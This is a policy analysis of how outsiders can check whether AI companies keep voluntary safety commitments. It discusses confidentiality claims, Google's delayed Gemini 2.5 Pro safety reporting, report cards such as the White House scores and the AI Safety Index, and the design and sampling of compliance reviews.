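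Disclosing dangerous test content would mainly harm the public. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers ask it detailed questions and experts grade the answers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a family of its models, describes some answers in these tests as "technically precise and potentially actionable". Publishing them would spread the information the test is about. Google also keeps some test prompts from its own model developers so that they can't tune a model to pass. That is a good reason to withhold the questions, but not the score or the date of the test.

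Training methods are mostly a commercial secret. Much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads, and a rival that obtained it could save months of work. Homewood and colleagues add that a leak could weaken a country's competitive position. That is a public harm of a sort, though people in other countries might not see it as one. Few of the claims in the table require knowledge of training methods to check. The exception is the promise to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, because records of those assessments could reveal when a training run began and how it went.

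Companies also keep quiet about unreleased models, including what they can do and when they will come out. A leak would mainly help competitors. This information usually stops being sensitive once the model is released.

Contracts are different because the company may not be free to disclose what they cover. Wang and colleagues note that companies may lack the authority to publish information they have shared with governments or other companies. A customer may have demanded confidentiality about how it uses a model, and a government laboratory may have classified its test results. In such cases a checker has to ask the other party as well, and shouldn't treat the company's silence as evasion before doing so.

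Disclosure can harm the public or only the company, and the two kinds of harm call for different responses. If publishing a test would help someone build a weapon, the public is better off if the test stays secret, even if the company is willing to release it. If publishing it would only reduce the company's lead over a rival, the public might reasonably decide that having the information matters more. Companies have an incentive to describe harm to themselves as harm to the public.

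### Testing a claim of secrecy

A checker cannot assess a blanket statement that the safety records are confidential, so it should ask the company which passage it wants to withhold, who could misuse it, and how. For example, a security expert can evaluate the claim that an attacker could use the supplier's name on page 12 to look for known flaws.

The checker can then ask for the least revealing fact that would show whether the company kept its commitment. A test log may contain recipes for a toxin, but the checker needs to know only when the test ended and which version of the model it used. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that companies could probably publish more about their conduct without harming their finances, reputation or security.

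Other companies' practice is also useful evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists nine outside testers for one developer, including the American and British government institutes, and the subjects each one tested. The developer's entry also gives the longest continuous access before release as between two and three weeks. A company that calls its testers' names too sensitive to publish would have to explain why its case is different.

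A checker can tell sensitive information from merely embarrassing information by imagining that the record shows the company in a good light and asking whether disclosing it would still do damage. A plan of the security system would help attackers whether or not the company had kept its promises. The date of a risk assessment would hurt the company only if it was later than the model's release date, so a company that withheld it would be protecting its reputation. Homewood and colleagues mention bad press and the loss of intellectual property as possible results of a leak. Bad press does harm a company, but it can't justify hiding a broken commitment, since the purpose of a check is to let people judge the company on its record.

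This test gives the wrong result for unrepaired security flaws. Publishing a report is harmless if it lists no flaws, but revealing a serious one would both embarrass the company and help attackers. It makes sense to delay publication until the company has fixed the flaw, with a deadline so that the delay doesn't become permanent. All of this requires someone outside the company to see the withheld material, or at least a precise description of it.

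### The exception in the seventh Seoul commitment

Seoul commitment VII comes closest to giving the signatories a rule on secrecy. In AGORA's copy of the text, companies may withhold information on how they implement commitments I to VI if disclosure would "increase risk" (harm to the public) or "divulge sensitive commercial information" (harm to the company). The exception applies only if the harm would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit".

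On a fair reading, a company can't withhold information just because it is commercially sensitive. It has to weigh the damage from disclosure against the benefit to society. The grammar leaves some doubt about whether the same weighing applies to the first ground, increased risk. If it doesn't, a company could withhold anything whose disclosure would increase risk even slightly.

The bigger problem is that the commitment doesn't say who should weigh the company's losses from disclosure against the public's benefit, so the company does it. It knows its own losses in detail and has little reason to value the public's benefit highly. It doesn't have to publish its reasoning, or even say that it has withheld anything.

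The second half of commitment VII is meant to make up for this. Companies "should still share more detailed information" with "trusted actors", including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate". The text doesn't define a trusted actor or specify who must trust them. It also sets no date for sharing the information and doesn't require the recipient to do anything with it. A company could reasonably argue that it had complied by giving a sensitive report to a single official who never opened it.

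A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, even though its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London, and for Zhipu.ai it is China. The signatories' confidential information could therefore go to different governments, and none would have all of it. A British or Swiss checker would not be entitled to an American company's records unless the company chose to treat it as a trusted actor.

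The exception for commercial information covers commitments I to VI, so on its face it doesn't extend to commitment VIII, under which companies explain how outsiders take part in their risk assessments. A company therefore can't simply cite the exception to keep its testers' identities secret. It could still argue that commitment VIII requires only a general explanation of how outsiders are involved, without naming those who tested each model.

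### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and announced that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. On 3 April a Google product director, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a card at full launch. By then, TIME reported, Google had made the model available to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions.

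For *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. A spokesperson said the company had tested it internally before release, but didn't say whether either institute had evaluated it.

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It states that evaluations, including tests under Google's safety framework, "were held prior to release", but it gives no results for those tests and mentions no outside testers. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington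 think tank. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full launch. Only the first would break commitment I, and nobody outside the company could tell which was right.

On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that contained results from the framework tests. It referred to "third party external testers" without naming them. A technical report in June described their work at greater length but didn't name them either.

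On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), a letter to its chief executive organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They wanted Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timeline for safety reports, and state which outsiders tested each model and when. PauseAI's background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of commitment I by publishing its report late, and of "explicitly" violating commitment VIII by not stating whether governments had taken part.

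Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo checks "by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. Google also named three other testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it had shared the model with the British institute only after the 25 March release.

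The parliamentarians were right about the word "experimental", because a model that anyone can use exposes the public to its risks, whatever the company calls it. The charge under commitment VIII is also reasonable, as Google took five months to answer a simple question about government testing. But the commitment has no deadline and doesn't mention individual models, so Google could argue that it had already explained how outsiders were involved when it described its outside testing programme in general terms in an earlier technical report.

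Commitment I is harder to judge. It doesn't require outside testing, so sharing the model late with the British institute was not a breach in itself. Compliance depends on whether Google had assessed the risks of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 25 March, which its own documents leave unclear. In the 9 May update of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google explained that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence" that the new one was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google sets its alert thresholds well below dangerous levels, so that if one model stays under them, the next is unlikely to be dangerous. Relying on the previous model's results is a form of risk assessment, but a weaker one than testing the new model itself.

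Google did test Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, and found that the model had not reached a dangerous level but had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. In response, it sped up its work on safeguards. The card doesn't give the dates of these tests. If they came after 25 March, Google learned of the warning when the model was already in public use. The May card also no longer has the words "prior to release" in its description of the evaluations. The edit could be innocent, since the new card covered two versions of the model, but a checker would certainly ask about it.

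The numbers need checking as well as the dates. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a good human solution. The summary table in the May card lists the model's average score as 0.73, while the text puts it at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. Google explains in a note that it recalculated the table's figure using METR's method, but it apparently didn't update the text. Without the raw results, a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from the change of method.

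At least four facts remained out of the public's reach:

- when Google finished the framework tests on the version it released in March;
- whether any outsider tested that version before 25 March, since Google gave no dates for Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis, and its technical report describes outside tests mainly of a version from 6 May;
- whether the American government, Google's home government under the Seoul text, received the model or any confidential results;
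- what Google's internal safety council had in front of it when it approved the release.

Google could have settled the first two with a few dates, which would not have helped an attacker or a rival. Settling the third might have required the American government's consent. The safety council's minutes could well contain sensitive material, but the meeting's date and a list of the documents presented to the council would probably have been enough.

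Other companies have reported late too. TIME notes that OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and that by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said the group had focused on Google because it was nearby.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3, publishing the model card and safety results at release, though the AI blog thezvi complained that Google still hadn't named the outside testers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) publicly listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the testers of its models, including Gemini 3. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving outsiders "where required or appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to the company unless a law requires outside involvement.

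## How do report cards grade companies' commitments, and what have they found?

A report card is a published assessment that grades named companies against stated commitments or criteria. Most cards on AI companies rely on public documents, so a small team without special access can compare a dozen or more companies. Under this method, however, Google would lose points for the gaps in its documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro, regardless of which tests it had run. Graders have handled missing evidence in different ways, and their choice heavily affects the results.

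### Turning eight commitments into thirty questions

The clearest example of the method concerns the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023, before the first summit. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

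Wang and colleagues graded all sixteen companies. The eight commitments don't specify how much a company must do to meet them, so the researchers first took phrases from them word for word and turned these into 30 indicators, which are specific yes-or-no questions. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a suitably secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it for their jobs.

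| White House commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, inside and outside the company | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
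| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, making 480 judgements in all. For each one, they looked through the company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies, then ran a standard query on the AI search engine Perplexity to find documents they had missed. They used only what the company had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company got 1 point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 if they didn't or if the search found nothing.

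Two of the researchers scored every pair separately, and each recorded a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but about half of the final scores were 1s, and random scoring at that rate would produce agreement about half the time. The scorers therefore got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement. The team released every score with its justification, so readers can check individual judgements.

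### What the White House scores showed

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. In the published version, Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 4 points, or 13%. The mean is 52% or 53%, depending on the version of the paper. These scores are now a historical baseline, because they describe what companies had put in writing by the end of 2024 and refer to models that are several generations old.

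The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Forum members may take safety more seriously. They may also be better at documenting what they do, because the forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help them comply. The pledge also suited them better. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories mostly don't develop models, so a promise to guard model weights is a poor fit for them.

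The average score was highest for marking AI-generated content, partly because many of the fourteen companies that received all four points had no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. By contrast, a company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose this received no points for it.

The average score for weight security is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section of the published version, so one of the figures needs correcting. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The text lists it among eleven companies with no points on this commitment, but a chart of the scores gives it all three. Without those points, the average falls from 22.9% to 16.7%. Weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments either way, so the main finding doesn't change. But three doubtful judgements out of 480 moved a headline figure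 by six percentage points, and the same could happen with any commitment that a card grades on only two or three indicators.

A journalist had earlier reached broadly similar conclusions by asking the companies what they had done. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the first seven signatories on the pledge's first anniversary, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and reporting.

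### Grading the Seoul deadline

The White House pledge had no deadline, so a grader had to choose a date, but the Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), an AI watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, using 10 February as the deadline and comparing each company's policy with the components of the promise. The grades mainly reflect the group's opinion of the policies as written, but also consider how companies carried them out where there was evidence.

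According to the tracker, six companies had met the commitment at the deadline, four had partly met it and six had fallen short. The press release lists Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among those that did not meet every component. Meta and xAI had published documents, so they evidently lost marks for the content.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a separate list, is consistent with the count of six. In about March 2025, it listed twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories are probably the tracker's six. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

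Little has changed since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that December that the same twelve companies had published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index found that Mistral AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

Graders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but publication reveals little about what the company has promised. Meta's and Google's frameworks would both pass such a check, even though both qualify their commitments. Meta's framework of early 2025 offered security against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google's stated that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The Seoul promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous makes no exception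 for cost or for what rivals do.

Some graders have therefore gone through the frameworks line by line. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria each, making 780 judgements in total. This is a much better test of a policy's quality, but it doesn't test whether the company follows the policy, so a company could do very well with an excellent framework that it ignored.

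### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' overall safety practices, not just whether they kept their promises. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Only one indicator is specifically about the Seoul commitments, though several others cover practices in those commitments, such as outside testing before release. A company can also gain or lose credit for its lobbying, its military work, and whether it answered the institute's survey.

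The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Unlike Wang's team, they included journalism, outside benchmark results and the companies' answers to a 35-question survey. Seven independent experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score. It used the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

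The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the edition published the previous December.

| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety framework promised in Seoul, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Published; mostly in operation |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Published; implementation in progress |
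| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Published; implementation in progress |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Published; mostly in operation |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Signed; not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | Did not sign |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | Published; implementation in progress |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | Did not sign |
| Mistral AI | Not graded | F (0.33) | Signed; not published |

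The Summer 2026 edition was still the current one on the Future of Life Institute's home page in early December 2026.

Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 boundary. (One passage of the report still gives it a C+.) Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. Either change could easily move a score by more than 0.03.

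xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is more substantial, but it is hard to interpret. Reviewers cited "gaping holes" in the company's dangerous-capability tests and reports that people had used its Grok model to generate sexual images of minors. xAI also failed to return the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Some of the drop may therefore reflect missing answers rather than worse conduct, and nobody outside the panel can tell how much.

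The overall grade also depends on which domains are included. Existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, counts for a sixth of it. Anthropic got a D+ in that domain, and no other company did better. Without it, Anthropic's average would be a B-. The domain covers much that no summit pledge mentions, so although there may be good reasons to grade it given what the companies are trying to build, the overall grade is a poor measure of how well a company has kept its summit commitments.

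### Expert judgement against fixed rules

One of the most important findings of the Future of Life Institute's Index is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached their limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers on the Index's panel said Anthropic had gone from committing to pause to promising to consider it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

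All four companies would pass a yes-or-no test of whether they had published a framework, but an expert who compared the old and new versions could see that the promise had weakened. This does not by itself show that the companies have broken the Seoul pledge, which lets them revise their approach if they do so openly. The Index does not report that any of them has gone ahead with a model above its own threshold. But a company that did so because a rival had done the same would be breaking commitment IV, even if its current framework allowed it.

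The reviewers also pointed out things that the companies' own documents would not readily show. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests related to internal use of its models. It said that outsiders finished testing "after some period of broad internal use". None of the companies had run human uplift trials on the models in question, in which some participants attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, to see how much difference the model makes. Companies that used outside testers had often paid them or disclosed little about how free the testers were to publish.

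A drawback of this approach is that readers can't check the grades. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so there is no agreement figure comparable to the 75.6% that Wang and colleagues reported. A reader who disputes Google's C- for governance can see the evidence the panel had, but not who graded it, how they weighted it, or whether they agreed.

The written comments suggest that the weighting was uneven. Reviewers explicitly discussed military work only in Anthropic's case, although the report lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral AI as having sought defence partnerships too. They also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. When they assessed how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral AI treat whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate, while others remarked that nobody had reported any retaliation there. Silence is also hard to score on a yes-or-no card,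 but here each reviewer decided individually how to treat it.

To grade Chinese companies more fairly, the institute includes a summary of Chinese law for each domain in its evidence sheets. Chinese companies publish less about their own governance, and binding rules in China cover some of what Western companies promise voluntarily, such as reporting unlawful content to the authorities. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud apparently benefited, since the institute attributes their ratings partly to the regulatory environment rather than to their own actions.

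### What does a score of 60% mean?

Suppose a company documents that it has met 18 of 30 indicators and publishes nothing on the other 12. On a card like Wang's, it scores 60%. If its documents are accurate, its true compliance could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, because it may have met some or all of the other 12 without disclosing it.

The score can also rank companies in the wrong order. If Company A has met 18 indicators and documents all of them, while Company B has met 27 but documents only 15, A gets 60% and B gets 50%, even though B has kept more of its promises. The scores alone can't show whether this has happened.

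In the White House results, the corresponding range is 83% to 100% for OpenAI and 13% to 100% for Apple. Because the two ranges overlap, the scores don't establish that OpenAI complied better than Apple. It would be surprising if Apple had fulfilled every commitment without disclosing it, but that judgement comes from general knowledge about the companies, not from the report card.

The upper limit of 100% is often too high, because some zeros were given to companies that had published something relevant. Salesforce cited its programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws as evidence that it had met the commitment on outside reporting. It didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no point. This gives readers more reason to doubt that Salesforce met the indicator than if it had published nothing. Both cases count as zero in the total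 score, but readers can distinguish them using the published justifications.

The lower limit holds only if the documents are true. If three of the 18 documented practices exist only on paper, the lower limit falls to 15 indicators, or 50%. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what companies report and "must assume official reports are truthful". Even in the Seoul column of the table above, Anthropic's framework counts as mostly in operation because Anthropic said so in the survey.

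The Index shows most clearly on whistleblowing that a company's practice can differ from its policy. Reviewers found such a mismatch at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, for example, but the company had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. Outside reporting revealed this. Graders have no comparable outside source for most technical commitments, such as testing an unreleased model, and must rely on the company's text.

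### Should silence count as failure?

Graders have a good practical reason to give a silent company no points. The company has the evidence and can usually publish something with little difficulty, while a grader can't get it any other way. Leaving unanswered questions out of the score would be worse, because a company that documented its three best practices and hid the other 27 would score 100%.

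Wang and colleagues defend their rule on the grounds that the companies made their pledges publicly and have said they support transparency. They also consider it fair to use only what companies disclose, because each company then controls its own score. But this control also lets a company raise its score without changing anything internally, by publishing a web page about what it already does.

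Only one of the eight White House commitments, the sixth, was a promise to report anything to the public, and it accounts for 7 of the 30 indicators. Under the rule, a company that kept all eight commitments but published only what it had promised to publish could therefore score as little as 23%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies didn't promise to publish more than that. Their scores are best read as a measure of how much of each company's compliance the public can see.

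Companies may be acting responsibly when they say nothing about their security. Wang and colleagues make the usual reply that at least one company earned a point on every weight-security indicator, so others could probably disclose more without weakening their defences. This seems right for the sort of disclosure involved. Anthropic, for example, mentioned that its security standard included a programme for insider risks, which would hardly help a thief. But that statement is harmless largely because it contains little detail, which also means it proves very little. A description detailed enough to show that the programme works would be much more useful to an attacker. A report card based on public evidence can reward companies for mentioning such a programme, but it can't reasonably demand that they publish that much detail.

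The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, left the protection of model weights out of its grades because, it explains, companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This avoids giving any company an unfair zero, but a promise in both the White House and the Seoul texts goes ungraded, and a reader of the overall grade may not notice. Under either approach, graders cannot distinguish a company with excellent security from one with none unless they see confidential records.

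### Two cards on Meta

Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear on both the White House card and the Summer 2026 Index. Of the four, Meta's two results give the most different impressions. On the White House card, Wang and colleagues gave Meta 20 of 30 points (67%), which tied it with Amazon for fifth place among sixteen companies. On the Index, the Future of Life Institute gave it a D+.

The results differ partly because the graders assessed different things at different times. Meta got an F for existential safety in the Index, which the White House card barely covers. The Index's evidence was also seventeen months newer, and by then Meta had a new flagship model and a new version of its safety framework.

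The two cards differ more deeply on child safety, which both considered. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with Thorn, a group that fights child sexual abuse, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited a constructive step even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. They adopted this rule to treat all companies alike, since a commitment to "protecting children" includes no method for weighing one against the other. One of the institute's reviewers called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues", citing a $375 million jury finding. Meta got a D- for current harms.

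Both assessments can be right. Meta took steps to protect children, as it had promised, but children may still have come to serious harm on its platforms. The first card is useful for checking whether Meta kept the wording of its pledge, while the second is more informative about whether its products are safe for children.

A 2023 report card from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge gave Meta a different score, 48%. It compared company policies with practices that the British government had recommended. Meta lost points mainly on securing model weights and preventing misuse, which the centre linked to Meta's strong support for releasing weights openly. Wang and colleagues also gave Meta nothing for weight security. The White House commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, but that still includes the weights of a model a company plans to release,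 until it releases them.

The companies' ranking varies less between the two report cards than their grades do. OpenAI and Anthropic take the first two places on both cards, though in a different order, followed by Google and then Meta. Four companies are too few to prove much, and both cards favour companies that publish a lot. But because two teams reached similar rankings using different methods and evidence, the ranking has more support than either set of grades alone.

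### Have grades changed what companies do?

The best reason to think that report cards can matter comes from an older index, Ranking Digital Rights, which has graded telecommunications and technology companies since 2015 on how they respect users' rights. Kogen (2024) studied its 2018 edition through internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her work, the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information that strengthened their movements. This is evidence that grades help people put pressure on companies, but it doesn't show that the companies then behaved better.

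For AI companies, the clearest effect is on disclosure. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. The five were not all new respondents, since the institute later wrote that xAI had not missed a survey since the first edition. "First time" probably means that five companies had never answered the same survey before. Five answered again in 2026, including Meta but not xAI. The survey produces information that companies had not otherwise published, such as OpenAI's admission about the timing of outside tests.

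Meta's rise from a D to a D+ may reflect better conduct. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and more internal and external testing. But it also notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the European Union and the United States approached, so Meta had a reason to improve its documents whether or not anyone was grading it.

The Seoul deadline is a cleaner test of whether grades change what companies do, and the results are less encouraging. The Midas Project publicly marked six companies as having fallen short in February 2025. They could have gotten off that list easily by publishing a framework. Ten months later, METR's count of companies with published frameworks had not changed, and at least two of the six still had no framework in June 2026. Over the same period, four of the companies with the best grades weakened their promises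 to pause. Public grading evidently did not get the first group to publish or keep the second group to its promises.

Eight of the sixteen White House signatories had published statements on how they kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues compared these statements with the scores they had given and disagreed with several of the companies' accounts. Meta, for instance, treated publicly releasing information about its models as fulfilling the commitment to share information. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting, and gave credit for information sharing only when a company gave other companies or governments information it had not made public. The commitment's text doesn't settle which reading is right, so the disagreement was as much about what Meta had promised as about what it had done.

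They thought better of Anthropic's approach. Anthropic keeps a public page that lists all its voluntary commitments, from the White House to Seoul, with the actions it has taken to meet each one. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic took these actions, but it shows in advance which evidence the company considers relevant to each commitment, so a later grader and the company at least start from the same list.

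## How can an outside reviewer inspect a company's confidential records?

If a company says nothing about testing a model, a report card can't show whether it ran the tests. Someone who can read the test logs can usually tell. In a compliance review, an outside party examines a company's internal evidence to establish whether it followed its own safety framework or commitments. Such reviews are common in banking, aviation and nuclear power. By May 2025, two Seoul signatories, Anthropic and G42, had promised to commission them, according to Homewood and colleagues.

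There is no standard procedure for these reviews in frontier AI. Homewood and colleagues propose one, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding audit with many of the same steps. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement on a point isn't independent confirmation of it.

### Agreeing what to check

To check whether a company kept its Seoul promise to assess each model's risks before release, a reviewer would first agree with the company on which models and what period to cover, and what counts as a release.

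If the scope of a review is too narrow, an accurate finding can still mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that controls its public flagship model well but also runs a riskier one, perhaps a version for a single customer or an internal tool with wider permissions. They want auditors to be free to widen the scope when something unexpected turns up. A finding can also go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the company has relaxed a filter or given the model a new tool.

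The company and the reviewer also need to agree on criteria for judging compliance. The easiest method is to grade the company's promises as written, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Readers can easily understand the results, but the grade for a vague promise depends on how the reviewer interprets it.

For more serious reviews, Homewood and colleagues suggest a control framework. The company, or a firm it hires, turns each promise into objectives and lists the specific practices, called controls, that would achieve them. In their mock example, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. Its five controls include naming two staff members to monitor the safety case and reviewing threats every quarter. The reviewer marks each control as implemented or not.

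The paper also considers grading a company's processes on a five-level maturity scale. A company that barely forecasts its models' abilities would be at level one, and one whose forecasts fully inform management decisions would be at level three. According to the paper, this probably goes beyond a compliance review, since compliance corresponds to only one of the levels.

Controls are similar to the indicators on Wang and colleagues' report card, except that the reviewer can check them against internal evidence. But a company that writes its own controls can choose easy ones. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures, and suggest registering them before anyone knows the results so that nobody can adjust them to fit the findings.

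### Access to documents, staff and systems

Before the company shares anything, it needs a confidentiality agreement with the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues propose that the agreement specify what the reviewer may examine, how the reviewer may use and store it, and what happens after a leak. They also want independent mediation, because a dispute over one document could otherwise delay the whole review. The agreement should also state what the reviewer may publish.

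Homewood and colleagues list 24 sources a reviewer could use and rate how confidential each one is. They give a low rating to organisation charts and descriptions of procedures, a medium rating to board minutes, approval emails and staff interviews, and a high rating to test results, system logs and model weights. They also rate internal reports as low, which seems too low for a report on a bioweapons test.

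These ratings are fairly encouraging for the Seoul promise on risk assessment. The minutes and approval emails that would show who had seen the risk report get only a medium rating, and a reviewer needs little more than dates and version numbers from the test logs. From these records, a reviewer could probably have determined when Google finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Interviews help show whether people follow the written procedure. But employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about breaching their confidentiality agreements, or have a financial interest in the next release. Companies also have a legal reason for caution, since a review showing that they knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys, protection for whistleblowers,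 and a clear statement from management of what staff may tell the reviewer.

A reviewer with access to the company's systems might watch an employee take a model through the whole release process, or run tests on the model directly. This is the best way to find out whether a safeguard works, but it takes specialist skills and a lot of computing power.

Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses to provide something without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This is fairer than giving a silent company no points on a report card, because the reviewer has asked for a particular record and heard the company's reasons for withholding it.

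### How many records are enough?

A reviewer can't read everything, so part of the work is checking a sample. Homewood and colleagues suggest testing a random set of controls for each objective but don't say how many. The number needed depends on how common breaches are and how many records there are in total.

Take a company with many thousands of records of staff access to model weights, and suppose that 5% of them show a breach of its rules. A record picked at random has a 95% chance of being clean. The chance that 59 random records are all clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or about 4.8%. The reviewer therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. Rarer breaches require much larger samples:

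| Share of records that show a breach | Random records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Finding 59 clean records is good evidence that fewer than about 5% of the company's records show a breach. It doesn't show that the company has never broken its rules, so it may not be reassuring if one stolen copy of the weights would be a disaster.

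The calculation also assumes that the reviewer draws the sample at random from a complete list. If the company picks the records, or leaves out ones that might reveal a breach, the 95% figure does not apply. The calculation further assumes that the reviewer recognises every breach in the sample. A reviewer who spots only half of the breaches has about a 78% chance of finding at least one in the same sample of 59.

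Sampling works badly for small sets. Suppose a company has released 20 models and failed to assess one of them before release. A reviewer who checks ten at random has a 50% chance of finding the unassessed model, and would have to check 19 for a 95% chance. It makes sense to check all 20, especially as each release matters much more than a single line in an access log. The same applies to Homewood and colleagues' mock objective, which has five controls. If one is missing, a reviewer who tests two at random will overlook it 60% of the time.

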